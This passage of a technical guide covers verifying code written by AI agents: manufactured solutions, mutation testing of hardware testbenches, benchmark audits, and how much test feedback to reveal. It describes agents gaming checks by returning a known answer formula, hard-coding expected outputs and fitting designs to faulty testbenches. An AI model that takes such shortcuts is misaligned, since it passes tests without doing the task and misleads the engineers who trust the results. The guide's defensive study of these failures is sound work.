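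| GAMESS | Identical printed digits | Two people for each merge | Build settings and output filters, and reference outputs that agents recorded |
| ORB5X | No worse than before, then close agreement in complete runs | A developer for each change | The developer's judgement and three test simulations |

Matching the original also preserves its faults. The GAMESS agents found two routines that declared the same block of shared memory with different numbers of integers, and recorded this as a known issue.

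### Checks when no reference program exists

A program for new science often has no earlier version to match. The engineer can still test it on a problem with a known answer. In the method of manufactured solutions, the engineer chooses the answer first and works backwards to a problem that has it.

Suppose a metal bar of length 1 has both ends held at zero degrees. In suitable units, its steady temperature u and the heat supplied f satisfy −u″ = f, where u″ is the second derivative of u with respect to position x along the bar. If we choose u = sin(πx) as the answer, differentiating it twice gives the heat that produces it, f = π² sin(πx). The program receives f and computes a temperature, which the harness compares with sin(πx).

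A program that divides the bar into small steps will not match exactly, but its error should shrink predictably as the steps get smaller. *PDE-SHARP* (2025), which describes a system for generating such solvers, estimates the rate from the errors E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> at two step sizes h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>:

p = log(E<sub>1</sub>/E<sub>2</sub>) / log(h<sub>1</sub>/h<sub>2</sub>)

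The result p is the convergence order. The standard method for the bar has order 2, so halving the step should divide the error by four. This table gives the calculated errors for a correct solver and for one that wrongly multiplies the heat by 1.01.

| Step size | Error, correct solver | Order | Error, faulty solver | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00827 | | 0.01835 | |
| 0.05 | 0.00206 | 2.0 | 0.01208 | 0.6 |
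| 0.025 | 0.00051 | 2.0 | 0.01052 | 0.2 |

A tolerance of 2% would accept both solvers at the coarsest step. The order of convergence reveals the fault in the second solver, because its error levels off near 1% instead of shrinking towards zero.

Without a known answer, an engineer can measure only how quickly the results at successive step sizes approach each other. Both solvers in the table would show order 2 on this self-convergence test, because the faulty one converges just as quickly, but to the wrong temperature. The test can reveal a badly implemented method but not a wrong equation.

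*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) used both tests to check a collection of solvers for training language models. The manufactured solutions gave an order of 2.00 for an equation describing flow through porous material whose properties vary smoothly. A manufactured solution tests only the conditions it contains, so a smooth one provides little evidence about how a solver handles sharp boundaries or shocks.

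The method also loses much of its value if the agent derives the test problem. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a review, describes an agent that generates the manufactured solutions and their source terms itself. If such an agent leaves the same term out of both the solver and the test, the measured order of accuracy will still look correct. The engineer should derive the source term from the written specification, or have a separate program do it.

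A manufactured problem can also reveal its answer. An agent that sees f = π² sin(πx) can work out that the solution is sin(πx) and return that formula without solving the equation numerically. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (2026) points out that this shortcut passes an accuracy check because the answer is correct. A program can even run a real solver and then return the formula instead of the solver's result. An error close to zero on a very coarse grid is a warning sign, since an ordinary solver could not achieve it. Final tests should include hidden problems with no simple formula for the answer.

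Physical laws provide another check. In a closed system, the total mass and energy should stay constant apart from rounding and known numerical losses. A violation usually points to a real error, but a program can obey the law and still be wrong. A program that spreads heat through an insulated bar at twice the correct speed still conserves the total heat, and so does one that never changes the temperature. Relying too heavily on such general properties was one of the two most common weaknesses in the finite element study.

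*AutoNumerics* (2026), a system in which agents build solvers, substitutes the computed solution back into the equation and measures how far the two sides differ. This check needs no known answer, but it cannot detect that the agent chose the wrong equation. The harness must check the boundary and initial conditions separately, since many functions can satisfy the same equation.

These checks miss different errors, so combining them makes sense. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that checks whether a problem has a stable, unique solution, whether the program converges, and how large its error can be. Across 134 test cases in 12 fields, the share of silent failures fell from 42% to 1.5%. However, the judge is also an agent, and its checks need the same protection from the agent that writes the code.

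When the aim is to find a better model or design rather than to solve a known equation, the harness needs a score. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes PhysKit, a framework for agents that run such searches for hours or days. The researcher approves the goal and the scoring program, and PhysKit freezes both. Before the search begins, the scoring program must give the right results on known cases, and a baseline experiment tests the whole process.

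One agent searched for a neural network to reconstruct electric currents from magnetic images. Training the same network twice gives slightly different scores, so a lucky run can look like progress. The agent trained promising networks three times and accepted an improvement only if it exceeded this variation. The best network reduced the error by about 33% on a fixed set of synthetic images. The score does not show how much of that gain would carry over to real measurements.

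Freezing a score prevents the agent from changing it but doesn't make it a good measure of the truth. Reed and colleagues give the example of fitting a model to data, where a close fit may mean that the model is right or that it is flexible enough to fit the noise. In another search, an agent tried 101 models of how a defect in a crystal responds to light, and with that many candidates a close fit is weaker evidence. For such problems, Reed and colleagues recommend additional measures, such as checking whether the remaining errors follow a pattern and running the fitting procedure on simulated data for which the researcher knows the correct answer.

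## Measuring whether the testbench catches faults

A testbench that has passed every design so far may be unable to fail any. To find out, an engineer can put faults into a correct design and count how many the testbench catches. This technique, called mutation testing, dates from the 1970s. Each faulty copy of the design is called a mutant, and a testbench that fails a mutant is said to kill it.

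### Seeding faults in the adder

These two lines describe a correct saturating adder. The notation `9'd255` means the number 255 in nine bits.

```verilog
wire [8:0] sum = a + b;
assign y = (sum > 9'd255) ? 8'd255 : sum[7:0];
```

An engineer can use it to measure the four-pair table as follows.

1. Run the harness on the correct design. If it fails, stop, because the mutants would probably fail for the same reason.
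2. Create the mutants. A script copies the design and makes one small change in each copy, such as swapping an operator or inverting a signal.
3. Discard the copies that do not compile. They never reach the testbench, so they are no evidence about it.
4. Run the unchanged harness on each remaining mutant, with a time limit.
5. Count the mutants that fail (kills), those that pass (survivors) and those that exceed the limit (time-outs).
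6. Examine each survivor, and add a test if it reveals a gap.

| Mutant | Change | Result on the four pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+` becomes `-` | 20 and 30 give 255 instead of 50 | Killed |
| 2 | `>` becomes `<` | 0 and 0 give 255 instead of 0 | Killed |
| 3 | `8'd255` becomes `8'd254` | 200 and 100 give 254 instead of 255 | Killed |
| 4 | `9'd255` becomes `9'd256` | All match | Survived |
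| 5 | `>` becomes `>=` | All match | Survived |
| 6 | The word `assign` is missing | Does not compile | Discarded |

The kill rate is the share of compiled mutants that the testbench kills:

kill rate = kills / (kills + survivors + time-outs)

The kill rate here is 3/5, or 60%. Mutant 4 is the earlier adder that goes wrong only when the sum is exactly 256. Including the input pair (200, 56) in the table kills this mutant and raises the rate to 80%.

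A test kills a mutant only if it runs the changed code, the change alters a value, the altered value reaches an output, and the checking script compares that output. *Mutation Testing Optimisations using the Clang Front-end* (2022) recommends using these four conditions to diagnose weak tests. Mutant 4 fails the second condition because all four pairs run its comparison but none sums to 256, so no value changes. If a mutant corrupts an output that the testbench never logs, adding inputs will not help, and the engineer has to extend the checking script.

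A mutant of the clocked adder that never sets `out_valid` could leave a testbench waiting forever, so the harness needs a rule for time-outs. According to the same paper, a time-out usually counts as a kill. This is reasonable if the harness also fails any submitted design that times out and the correct design finishes well within the limit. But Bhadra found that running many simulations at once can slow some of them past the limit, which makes surviving mutants look like kills. GateTruth therefore runs mutants one at a time, retries a time-out with a longer limit, and counts a second time-out against the testbench.

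### Mutants that behave like the original

No test can kill mutant 5, because it takes a different branch from the original only when the sum is exactly 255, and both branches then output 255. If such mutants stay in the count, even a perfect testbench scores below 100%. Without mutant 5, the improved table kills all four remaining mutants.

These equivalent mutants are common. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) puts them at 10% to 40% of all mutants in software, and cites a later estimate of 23%. *Cerebro* (2021) notes that no program can identify all of them and that people misjudge about 20% of the mutants they inspect. According to YosysHQ's *Methodology*, a mutation in a clocked circuit may change a bit only in cycles when the accompanying "valid" signal is low, so the circuit still works as intended.

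That guide is for MCY, an open-source tool that mutates circuits and uses a formal equivalence check to sort the mutants the testbench misses. The check searches for a valid input on which the mutant and the original differ. Combining its result with whether the testbench passes or fails gives four possible outcomes.

| Testbench | Equivalence check | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the mutant | Finds a difference | The testbench caught a real fault |
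| Passes the mutant | Finds a difference | The testbench has a gap |
| Passes the mutant | Finds none | The mutant is harmless, so leave it out |
| Fails the mutant | Finds none | One of the two checks is wrong |

The kill rate is then the fraction of real faults that the testbench catches, and the engineer can aim for 100% instead of guessing a lower target.

The engineer has to tell the equivalence check which inputs are valid and which outputs matter. YosysHQ's *Writing the equivalence check* warns that conditions that are too narrow make harmful mutants look harmless. Conditions that are too broad are easier to notice, because the original design then appears to differ from itself. MCY therefore always includes an unchanged "mutant", which must pass both checks.

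YosysHQ's *Introduction to Mutation Coverage with Yosys (MCY)* starts with 10 mutants to test the setup and then uses 1,000. Ten are too few for a measurement, because a testbench that misses 10% of all possible mutants still has a 35% chance of catching all of them in a random sample of ten. With a sample of fifty, that chance falls to 0.5%.

Mutation testing also needs a correct design, which an engineer starting a new project may not have. The engineer can write a slow, simple version for this purpose, or wait until the agent's design passes and mutate that. In the second case, the kill rate measures how well the testbench would detect a change from the design's current behaviour, which is useful if the agent will keep editing it, but it can't show that the current behaviour is correct.

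### An audit of 46 testbenches

Bhadra used GateTruth's mutation engine to audit RTLLM v2.0, a public benchmark of 50 designs for scoring models that write RTL. Each design comes with a reference version and a testbench. Four references did not pass their testbenches in Bhadra's setup, which left 46 to mutate.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutants | 775 |
| Killed / survived / timed out twice | 440 / 320 / 15 |
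| Pooled kill rate, 440/775 | 56.8% |
| Median kill rate per design | 74.0% |
| Designs below 95% | 33 of 46 |
| Designs at 100% | 13 of 46 |
| Designs at 0% | 3 of 46 |

The median gives every design equal weight, whereas the pooled rate gives more weight to designs with many mutants. The pooled rate is lower because those designs had lower kill rates. The median kill rate was 61.4% in the third of designs with the most mutants (15 to 115 each) and 100% in the third with the fewest.

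The 95% floor is the standard Bhadra set for GateTruth's own testbenches. When a design has fewer than 20 mutants, its testbench must catch every one to meet that floor, and half of the RTLLM designs had 10 or fewer. But small mutant counts do not explain the overall result, since half of the 46 designs scored below 75% and the larger designs did worst.

The three designs at 0% had only 1, 6 and 10 mutants, so Bhadra examined the individual survivors. The design with one mutant is an 8-bit adder. The mutation inverts every bit of the sum, so 20 + 30 gives 205 instead of 50, and every other pair of inputs also gives a wrong answer. A testbench that correctly compared the sum even once would have failed this mutant. This one survivor is therefore enough to show that either the testbench never makes the comparison or the result does not affect the verdict.

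The design with six mutants generates a square wave, and its testbench also accepted an inverted output. The third design detects signal edges. All ten of its mutants made a register keep its old value, so the 0% result shows only that the testbench misses this kind of fault.

The mix of faults also affects the pooled rate. Mutants in which an assignment keeps its old value made up 47% of the total. The testbenches missed 80% of the mutants that inverted bits within an expression, but only 12% of those that inverted a registered output. The same testbenches would have had a higher kill rate if the tool had generated more output inversions.

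The 15 time-outs matter less, since counting them as kills would raise the pooled rate only from 56.8% to 58.7%. One multiplier had no surviving mutants but scored 81.8% because two timed out. Leaving out the time-outs would raise its score to 100% and reduce the number of designs below the floor from 33 to 32.

Equivalent mutants are a larger uncertainty because Bhadra did not remove them. If 23% of the 775 mutants were equivalent, as in the software estimate, the pooled rate would be 440/597, or 74%. If 40% were equivalent, the rate would be about 95%. The audit therefore doesn't show that the testbenches missed 320 real faults. The inverted outputs are stronger evidence because those faults are certainly real.

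*VeriBugBench* reports similar results for other Verilog projects. The projects' original testbenches revealed a difference in 2,256 of 7,358 mutants (31%), and inputs written by a language model raised this to 2,608 (35%). Many of the remaining mutants may again be equivalent to the original code.

### Errors in the measuring tool

The testbenches for 46 of GateTruth's own 60 design tasks killed at least 95% of their mutants. Bhadra at first reported incorrectly that all 60 did.

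The first correction concerned equivalent mutants, which behave like the original. For 12 tasks, Bhadra had listed a total of 72 mutants that seemed equivalent, and the tool left them out. When Bhadra ran them, the testbenches killed 36, which proves that those were not equivalent. The other 36 survived but may still differ from the original. Putting all 72 back reduced the number of testbenches above the floor to 49.

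An external review then found that the tool counted three events as kills: a failed simulation, a failure to compile, and a failed formal check of a stated property. Only a failed simulation is evidence about the testbench. Under the corrected count, three more testbenches fell below 95%. One of them, for a saturating accumulator (a circuit that keeps a running total and stops at a maximum), killed 14 of 15 mutants (93.3%). Only a formal check had caught the last one.

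The same review found a more serious error. GateTruth keeps the hidden tests in a separate folder. If that folder was missing, every run failed during setup, and the tool recorded each failure as a kill. When Bhadra reproduced this on a small counter, the tool reported that the testbench had killed 11 of 11 mutants. The tool now runs the unmodified design first and stops if that fails.

| Count of testbenches at or above 95% | What the tool had wrongly included or left out |
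|---|---|
| 60 of 60 | |
| 49 of 60 | It left out mutants that Bhadra had judged equivalent |
| 46 of 60 | It counted compile failures and formal checks as kills |

A tool that measures tests therefore needs its own tests. Bhadra gave GateTruth a testbench that always passes, and the tool correctly reported a kill rate of 0%. This negative control shows that the tool does not report kills when the testbench detects nothing. Running the testbench on the unmodified design, which should pass, guards against the opposite problem, a setup in which everything fails.

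Other projects also check their graders with both correct and broken programs. The harness in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) accepted all 421 reference solutions and rejected every bad program the team tried, including some that returned nothing and some that forged the pass message. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a hidden test suite rejected 15 of 16 deliberately broken programs. It missed one that wrongly reordered the caller's list, because the test for that behaviour used a list that was already in order, so the program left it unchanged.

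A control can also show that a check measures the wrong thing. In *AfterVibe* (2026), one grader ran the test commands that came with each programming task. On 72 tasks where it passed the correct code, it also passed 58% of the code from before the change and 51% of the wrong code. Many of the commands only confirmed that the program could be built.

### Expected values that change with the fault

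A testbench may also miss a fault because it gets its expected value from the design it is testing. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes such a case in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly an oval whose width depends on their speed. One mutant lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the oval 24% too narrow. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but the mutant passed because the test calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function, using the same wrong speed.

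No additional input would have exposed this fault. Canedo rewrote the test to take its values from published flight procedures, and the rewritten test killed 8 more of that module's 46 mutants. A hardware harness can miss a fault in the same way if its testbench reads the maximum value of 255 from the design's settings file. If the agent changes that value to 127, the design and the expected outputs change together. The harness should therefore keep its own copy of every constant.

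Canedo had checked each test by hand with one mutant before the study. The same person wrote the test and chose the mutant, so neither covered faults that person had not thought of. Generating the mutants with a tool avoids this problem.

### Kill rates for numerical code

In scientific code, the kill rate depends on the tolerance as well as the inputs. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, mutated programs for 188 problems from KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU code. They kept a mutant only if they found a valid input that exposed its fault. This excludes equivalent mutants without having to prove them equivalent, but it may also exclude real faults that are hard to trigger.

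The benchmark's own check missed 1,248 of the remaining 7,384 faults, or 16.9%. The rate varied greatly with the kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus becomes minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Rows and columns swapped | 14.4% |
| Boundary | The last elements skipped | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | A wait between parallel steps removed | 27.8% |
| Precision | A running total kept with too few digits | 78.6% |

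The check catches 91% of arithmetic faults, but an engineer who tried only those would not learn how often it misses precision errors. It misses them because its tolerance is loose. One problem asks for 393,216 probabilities that add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025. The check allows an error of 0.01, so a program that returns zero everywhere passes.

*Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) compares several tolerance rules on the same 124 faulty programs and the same inputs. Fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83 of the programs, and a checker designed for low-precision arithmetic caught 116, a gap that more random inputs would not close.

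A stricter check can raise the kill rate by failing correct programs too. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published method that tests programs with random numbers of very different sizes. The method caught more faults than the benchmark's own inputs, but it also rejected correct programs 107 times because ordinary rounding errors exceeded the tolerance. Du and colleagues therefore discarded any input on which the correct program failed. An engineer should do the same and report false rejections next to the kill rate.

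### Faults that no agent chose

In their second cryptography project, Park and colleagues had agents write mutants as well as tests. A check counted as finished only when it passed the real code and failed every mutant. The checks for the host software caught all 402 mutants, and those for a test-running script caught all 53. The scores were bound to be perfect because the agents reworked each check until it caught every mutant. The results show that the checks can fail on faulty code, but not how many other faults they would miss.

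To estimate how well the testbench catches faults, the team used the mutation command in Yosys, the open-source synthesizer behind MCY. The command changes one randomly selected bit in the logic network that Yosys builds from the RTL. The team applied it to three hardware modules whose simulation tests all passed.

| Module | Mutants | Kill rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transform, the main arithmetic step in both standards | 199 | 92% |
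| Verifier, which checks signatures | 100 | 67% |
| Decapsulation, which recovers a shared key | 100 | 53% |
| All three | 399 | 76% |

The tests killed 303 of the 399 mutants and missed 96. An equivalence check then proved that 19 of the survivors behave like the original and that 22 do not. It could not decide the other 55. The kill rate among mutants that really change the circuit's behaviour therefore lies between two bounds:

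- If all 55 undecided mutants are real faults, only the 19 equivalent ones drop out: 303 / (399 − 19) = 303/380 = 80%.
- If all 55 are equivalent, they drop out as well: 303 / (399 − 19 − 55) = 303/325 = 93%.

Even the upper figure leaves 22 proven faults that no test caught. This result is not directly comparable with RTLLM's 56.8%, because the two projects used different kinds of mutants and Park and colleagues counted time-outs as kills.

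The 100% and 76% scores also came from different code, so the gap between them doesn't show that agents choose easy faults. When an agent wrote 30 mutants for each of the three hardware modules, the existing tests killed 93%, 87% and 70% of them. These rates are somewhat higher than for the tool's mutants, but with so few mutants none of the differences was statistically significant. The rule of reworking a check until it kills its mutants probably affects the scores more than who wrote the mutants.

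The surviving mutants revealed specific gaps in the tests. The ML-KEM standard requires decapsulation to return a random-looking key instead of an error when it receives an invalid message, so that an attacker learns nothing. None of the tests measured for that module sent an invalid message. One of the verifier's tests killed none of the 33 mutants that had survived the earlier tests.

An agent used the surviving mutants to write five new tests in under two hours. It took the expected values from the specification, not from the circuit's output. The team froze the tests and then drew 50 new mutants per module.

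| Module | Old tests | Old and new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transform | 88% | 88% |
| Verifier | 76% | 82% |
| Decapsulation | 48% | 74% |
| All three | 70.7% | 81.3% |

In decapsulation the new tests killed 37 of the 50 mutants, up from 24. With so few mutants, the true gain could be anywhere from 16 to 40 percentage points. Three of the 13 additional kills did not come from comparing the module's outputs, and without them the kill rate would be 68% instead of 74%. The agent also knew the random seed for the new mutants, so it could have looked at them in advance. Its log shows that it generated them only after the tests were frozen, but keeping the seed secret would have removed the doubt.

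### What a high kill rate leaves open

Small artificial faults, called mutants, are useful only if tests that catch them also catch real mistakes. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined this in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, using tests that 11 language models wrote for Java programs with known bugs. Models whose tests caught more mutants also tended to find more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Among test suites from the same model, however, the correlation was weak. The share of mutants caught is therefore better evidence for choosing a model to write tests than for choosing between two testbenches from that model.

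These results apply when the model wrote its tests from correct code. If the code already contains the bug, a test that exposes the bug fails before any mutation, so the first step of the procedure excludes that test. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider mutation testing unsuitable for judging whether a model's tests will find bugs in the code it wrote them from.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the usual mutations may include too many simple slips in arithmetic and logic, and too few of the algorithmic errors that are common in numerical code. Engineers can partly correct for this by adding mutants based on mistakes from their own projects and by reporting a separate kill rate for each kind of fault.

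A testbench can also become tuned to its mutants. Du and colleagues used all their mutants to pick the two best inputs for each problem, and those inputs caught 98.0% of the mutants. When they used only half the mutants to pick the inputs, the inputs caught 94.8% of the other half. They also asked a language model to write inputs that would catch faults the benchmark had missed. The model did slightly better when given a description of the general kinds of fault (61%) than when given ten actual mutants (57%), apparently because it focused too closely on those ten.

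Ten of the 60 testbenches in Bhadra's suite had been revised to reach the 95% floor, starting from a median of 77.5%. After the corrections to the tool, only three of the ten reached it. Part of the apparent improvement had come from leaving out mutants that would have lowered the scores. An engineer can avoid both problems by improving the testbench with one set of mutants and measuring it with a new set that neither the engineer nor the agent has seen.

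A mutation can only change code that exists, so no mutant represents a missing feature. Park and colleagues' signature verifier lacked some of the checks that reject malformed signatures, and no single-bit change to the existing circuit could represent that omission. In the same project, the tests for a script that updates the card's memory killed all 66 mutants, but two reviewing agents later found that the script's recovery procedure could not run after a failed start, which is when the user would need it.

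The original wrapping adder has the same problem. Suppose the engineer mistakes it for a correct design and measures the table without its fourth pair:

| Change to `y = a + b` | 20 and 30 give | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `+` becomes `-` | 246 | Killed |
| `+` becomes `&` | 20 | Killed |
| `+` becomes <code>&#124;</code> | 30 | Killed |
| The sum is inverted | 205 | Killed |

The kill rate is 100%, yet the design does not saturate as the specification requires, and no pair in the table would reveal this. To find this gap, the engineer has to check that, for each requirement in the specification, at least one test would fail if the design ignored it.

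## Giving the agent feedback, and correcting a faulty testbench

An agent needs details of a failure to repair its design, but it can also use them to fit the design to the test. Once it learns that its adder must output 255 for 200 + 100, it can make the adder saturate or add a special case for those two inputs. The engineer therefore has to decide how much to reveal. The test can also be wrong, so the agent needs a way to object to it without changing it.

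### How much of the test to reveal

Suppose the agent has submitted the wrapping adder and the four-pair table determines whether it passes. The engineer could give the agent any of five kinds of access.

| Access | What the agent learns | What it can fit |
|---|---|---|
| Full test access | All inputs, expected outputs and the checking script | The whole table |
| A few public cases | Everything about pairs 1 and 2, nothing about the others | The public pairs |
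| Bounded error messages | "One overflow test failed" | The kind of input, but not the answer |
| Black-box simulation service | A verdict on each design it submits | Whatever it can work out by trial and error |
| Final verdict only | Nothing until the work is over | Nothing |

Full access to the testbench makes repair easiest and lets the agent notice a wrong expected value. An agent that gets only a final verdict can't fit its code to specific tests, but it also gets no hint of what it missed, such as that its adder should saturate. If the engineer lets it retry after a failure, it can use the repeated verdicts as a slow black-box test service.

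A service reveals more about the expected outputs when its messages are more detailed and when the agent can submit more often. Suppose the agent knows that one test uses the inputs 200 and 100, and the service returns only pass or fail for that test. With 256 possible outputs, the agent would need about 128 guesses on average to find the answer and hard-code it. If the message includes the expected output, the agent needs only one failed run. Short messages therefore work best with a limit on submissions.

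Short messages also help keep the agent within its context limit. Yubeaton and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a plausible random-number generator and simulated it. The simulation printed a value for every clock cycle, and by cycle 6,080 the log had helped push the conversation past the model's limit of about a million tokens. The run crashed before the agent could submit. A count of mismatches and the details of one of them would have been enough.

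An error message can also name the requirement that the design broke. *CorrectRTL* (2026) uses assertions for this kind of feedback, partly because complete testbenches and reference models become harder to generate as designs grow. An assertion is a property that must always hold. For the saturating adder, `y` must never be smaller than `a`. The wrapping adder violates this for 200 + 100 because it outputs 44, which is less than 200. A message that this property failed helps the agent find the overflow without giving it an expected output to copy.

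A sensible default is to give the agent some tests in full for development and to judge its code on hidden tests with different inputs. If the engineer reveals a hidden test to help the agent, that test joins the public ones and a new hidden test should replace it, which takes little work with a reference model.

### Does running the simulator help?

In the March 2026 Verilog-agent study, running a simulation was the tool use most strongly associated with a correct design. Yubeaton and colleagues compared three versions of their agent, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

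| Version of the agent | Correct runs that used the simulator | Incorrect runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27.2% | 7.8% |
| Stricter prompt | 64.2% | 40.9% |
| Stricter prompt and more tools | 61.0% | 34.7% |

Compiling the code was a much weaker sign that a run was correct. In the basic version, 81% of correct runs and 72% of incorrect runs used the compiler, and in the other two versions the rates differed by less than one percentage point.

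The simulator may not have caused the difference. An agent that gets stuck on a hard task may never run a simulation, so task difficulty could explain part of the gap. Another model, GLM-4.7, used the simulator in 97% of its runs, nearly three times per run on average, and still solved fewer than half the problems. Yubeaton and colleagues suggest that it kept running the tools without making good use of their output.

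Access to tools had mixed effects. GPT Codex-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems with tools than without, by about 4 and 7 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 solved fewer, by 5 and 12 points, and MiniMax hardly changed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the agents with tools also had to find and edit the files, while the models without tools received everything in one prompt. Newer models are probably better at both, but an engineer should not assume that an agent with a simulator will use it or understand the result.

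### One public input and a hidden testbench

Ding, Zou and colleagues combined a small public test with a hidden one in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026). Their agents designed accelerators, circuits that speed up one particular computation, such as a step in running a language model. Each agent received the specification, a slow but correct C++ program, a fixed interface and a single test stimulus. It had five rounds of up to an hour each.

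After each round, the harness ran the submitted design on a hidden testbench, which covered a wider range of inputs and special cases taken from the specification. The next prompt gave the agent the results of the previous three rounds, including correctness, speed and use of the chip's resources. The hidden testbench therefore also acted as a black box that the agent could query very few times. The agent had only one public stimulus, but it could run the C++ program on its own inputs to get more expected outputs.

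The team strengthened each hidden testbench until it reached 100% branch coverage of the C++ program, meaning the tests ran every branch at least once. This is a useful minimum, but it is easy to reach. A C++ version of the saturating adder has one decision, whether the sum exceeds 255, so the input pairs (20, 30) and (200, 100) cover both branches. The faulty adder that fails only when the sum is exactly 256 would pass both tests.

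Coverage of the C++ program is also weak evidence that the tests exercise parts of the circuit that the program lacks, such as the logic that handles a full buffer. Ding and colleagues measured coverage on a reference RTL version as well, but an agent's design can be structured differently from both.

When GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote RTL directly for nine tasks, they produced valid designs in 15 of 18 cases. All three failures came from Gemini. A valid design had to fit on the chip and use no more than 60% of its resources, as well as produce correct outputs, and the paper does not report which of these requirements the failed designs missed. It also does not report how often a design passed the public stimulus but failed the hidden testbench, so the study does not measure how much the agents fitted their designs to the public test. An engineer who copies this arrangement should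 record both results for every submission.

*AutoVeriFix* (2025) gives a related figure, the share of designs that pass a generated testbench but are wrong:

false positive rate = 1 − (correct designs / designs that pass the testbench)

With GPT-4 on the RTLLM benchmark, the rate was 28.4% for the first version of the testbenches and fell to 7.6% after the system used coverage reports to improve them. GPT-4 is an old model, so the exact rates are out of date, but they show how much passing a limited test can depend on which inputs it includes.

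### Two references that fail their own testbenches

A harness that rejects correct designs gives the agent harmful feedback. Running the harness on its own reference design before any agent starts can reveal this problem. Four RTLLM references failed this check in Bhadra's audit. Two of them, `asyn_fifo` and `ring_counter`, use valid language features that the Icarus simulator does not support.

The reference for `radix2_div`, a circuit that divides whole numbers, fails three cases in its testbench. Bhadra quotes two of them, with the results in hexadecimal.

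| Division | Expected | Reference design |
|---|---|---|
| 123 / 123 | 0001 | 6400 |
| 156 / 10 | 00f6 | faf1 |

The expected value for 123/123 is clearly right. The other expected value makes sense if the numbers are signed, because the eight bits of 156 then represent −100 and f6 represents −10. Bhadra concludes that the reference computes wrong quotients. The failure appeared under two versions of the language, though in only one simulator.

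*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, by Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), instead lists `radix2_div` among the problems with a faulty testbench. A mismatch alone does not show whether the reference divides wrongly or the testbench applies its inputs or reads the result at the wrong time. Until someone finds out which, a pass or fail result from this testbench is not good evidence about an agent's design.

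The problem with `clkgenerator` is timing. The design produces a clock signal that flips every five time units, and the testbench reads the signal at the same instants. In simplified form, the two contain these lines:

```verilog
always #5 clk = ~clk;                              // design
always #5 if (clk !== want) errors = errors + 1;   // testbench
```

The simulator has to run both lines at time 5, and the Verilog standard does not define which runs first. Bhadra's run reported 20 failures, but another simulator could report none for the same files. Reading the signal halfway between two flips, as in the test of the clocked adder, would avoid this dependence on order.

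An agent that sees those 20 failures might shift its design's clock until they disappear. The design would then match one simulator's behavior and could fail in another.

### Why passing a faulty test is a bad sign

The stepwise-refinement study by Li and colleagues shows that agents do fit their designs to faulty tests. The team examined three public RTL benchmarks and found defects that affect the verdict in 26 of the 236 problems (11%). They sorted the 26 by the main defect:

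- In nine contradictory problems, the written specification requires one behaviour and the testbench another.
- Nine are unreliable, meaning that the testbench is faulty. `radix2_div` and `clkgenerator` are both in this group.
- In eight ambiguous problems, the specification allows several readings or is inconsistent, but the testbench accepts only one reading.

Li and colleagues then ran MAGE, a system of several cooperating agents, either with feedback from the benchmark's testbench while it worked or with only a testbench it had written itself. They also ran another agent system, ACE-RTL, with feedback from the benchmark's testbench. Each cell gives the number of problems passed with Gemini 3.8 Flash and then with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

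| System | 210 sound problems | 26 defective problems | The 9 contradictory ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE, benchmark testbench hidden | 203 / 202 | 7 / 11 | 0 / 1 |
| MAGE, with its feedback | 209 / 210 | 19 / 23 | 6 / 8 |
| ACE-RTL, with its feedback | 209 / 210 | 15 / 21 | 4 / 8 |

With Argon, the feedback raised MAGE's total from 213 to 233 of the 236 problems. But the number of passes on contradictory problems rose from one to eight, and a design can pass such a problem only by violating the written specification. Similarly, a table that lists 44 for 200 + 100 would lead an agent to remove the saturation from a correct adder.

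Argon passed more contradictory problems than Flash in all three rows. The numbers are small, but they give no reason to expect better models to avoid the problem. A more capable agent is also better at working out what a faulty test requires.

Some extra passes on defective problems are harmless, because feedback can supply information that the agent needs when a specification is ambiguous. *RTL-BenchMT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbench that works only with a module called `TopModule`, although the problem description never mentions that name. GPT-4o wrote the correct logic but failed because it named the module `TopLevel`. An agent that sees the error message can change the name and pass.

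The gain on the sound problems, from 202 to 210 with Argon, is also hard to interpret. Some of it probably comes from real repairs. But the same testbench provided both the feedback and the final score, so a design that worked only on the tested inputs would also count as a success. A separate hidden testbench could have distinguished such designs from real repairs.

Li and colleagues' own system turns the specification into a formal contract and proves that each step of the design satisfies it. Without access to the benchmark's testbench, it passed none of the nine contradictory problems, which is the right result. When the team added the testbench's required behaviour to each prompt and let it override the original text where the two conflicted, the system passed six. The proofs still ensured that the design satisfied its contract, but the contract now included the testbench's errors.

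### A procedure for disputes

An agent that believes a test is wrong should be able to object without editing the test or changing a correct design. Suppose the engineer's reference model saturates only when the sum exceeds 256, so the table wrongly lists 0 for 200 + 56. The agent's adder correctly outputs 255 and fails the test. The dispute then goes through five steps.

1. The agent files an objection with the smallest case that shows the disagreement. For a circuit with a clock, this is the shortest sequence of inputs after a reset. The design still counts as failing.
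2. Someone who wrote neither the design nor the test works out the correct output from the specification, preferably before seeing either side's answer.
3. That person decides what is at fault and records the reason.
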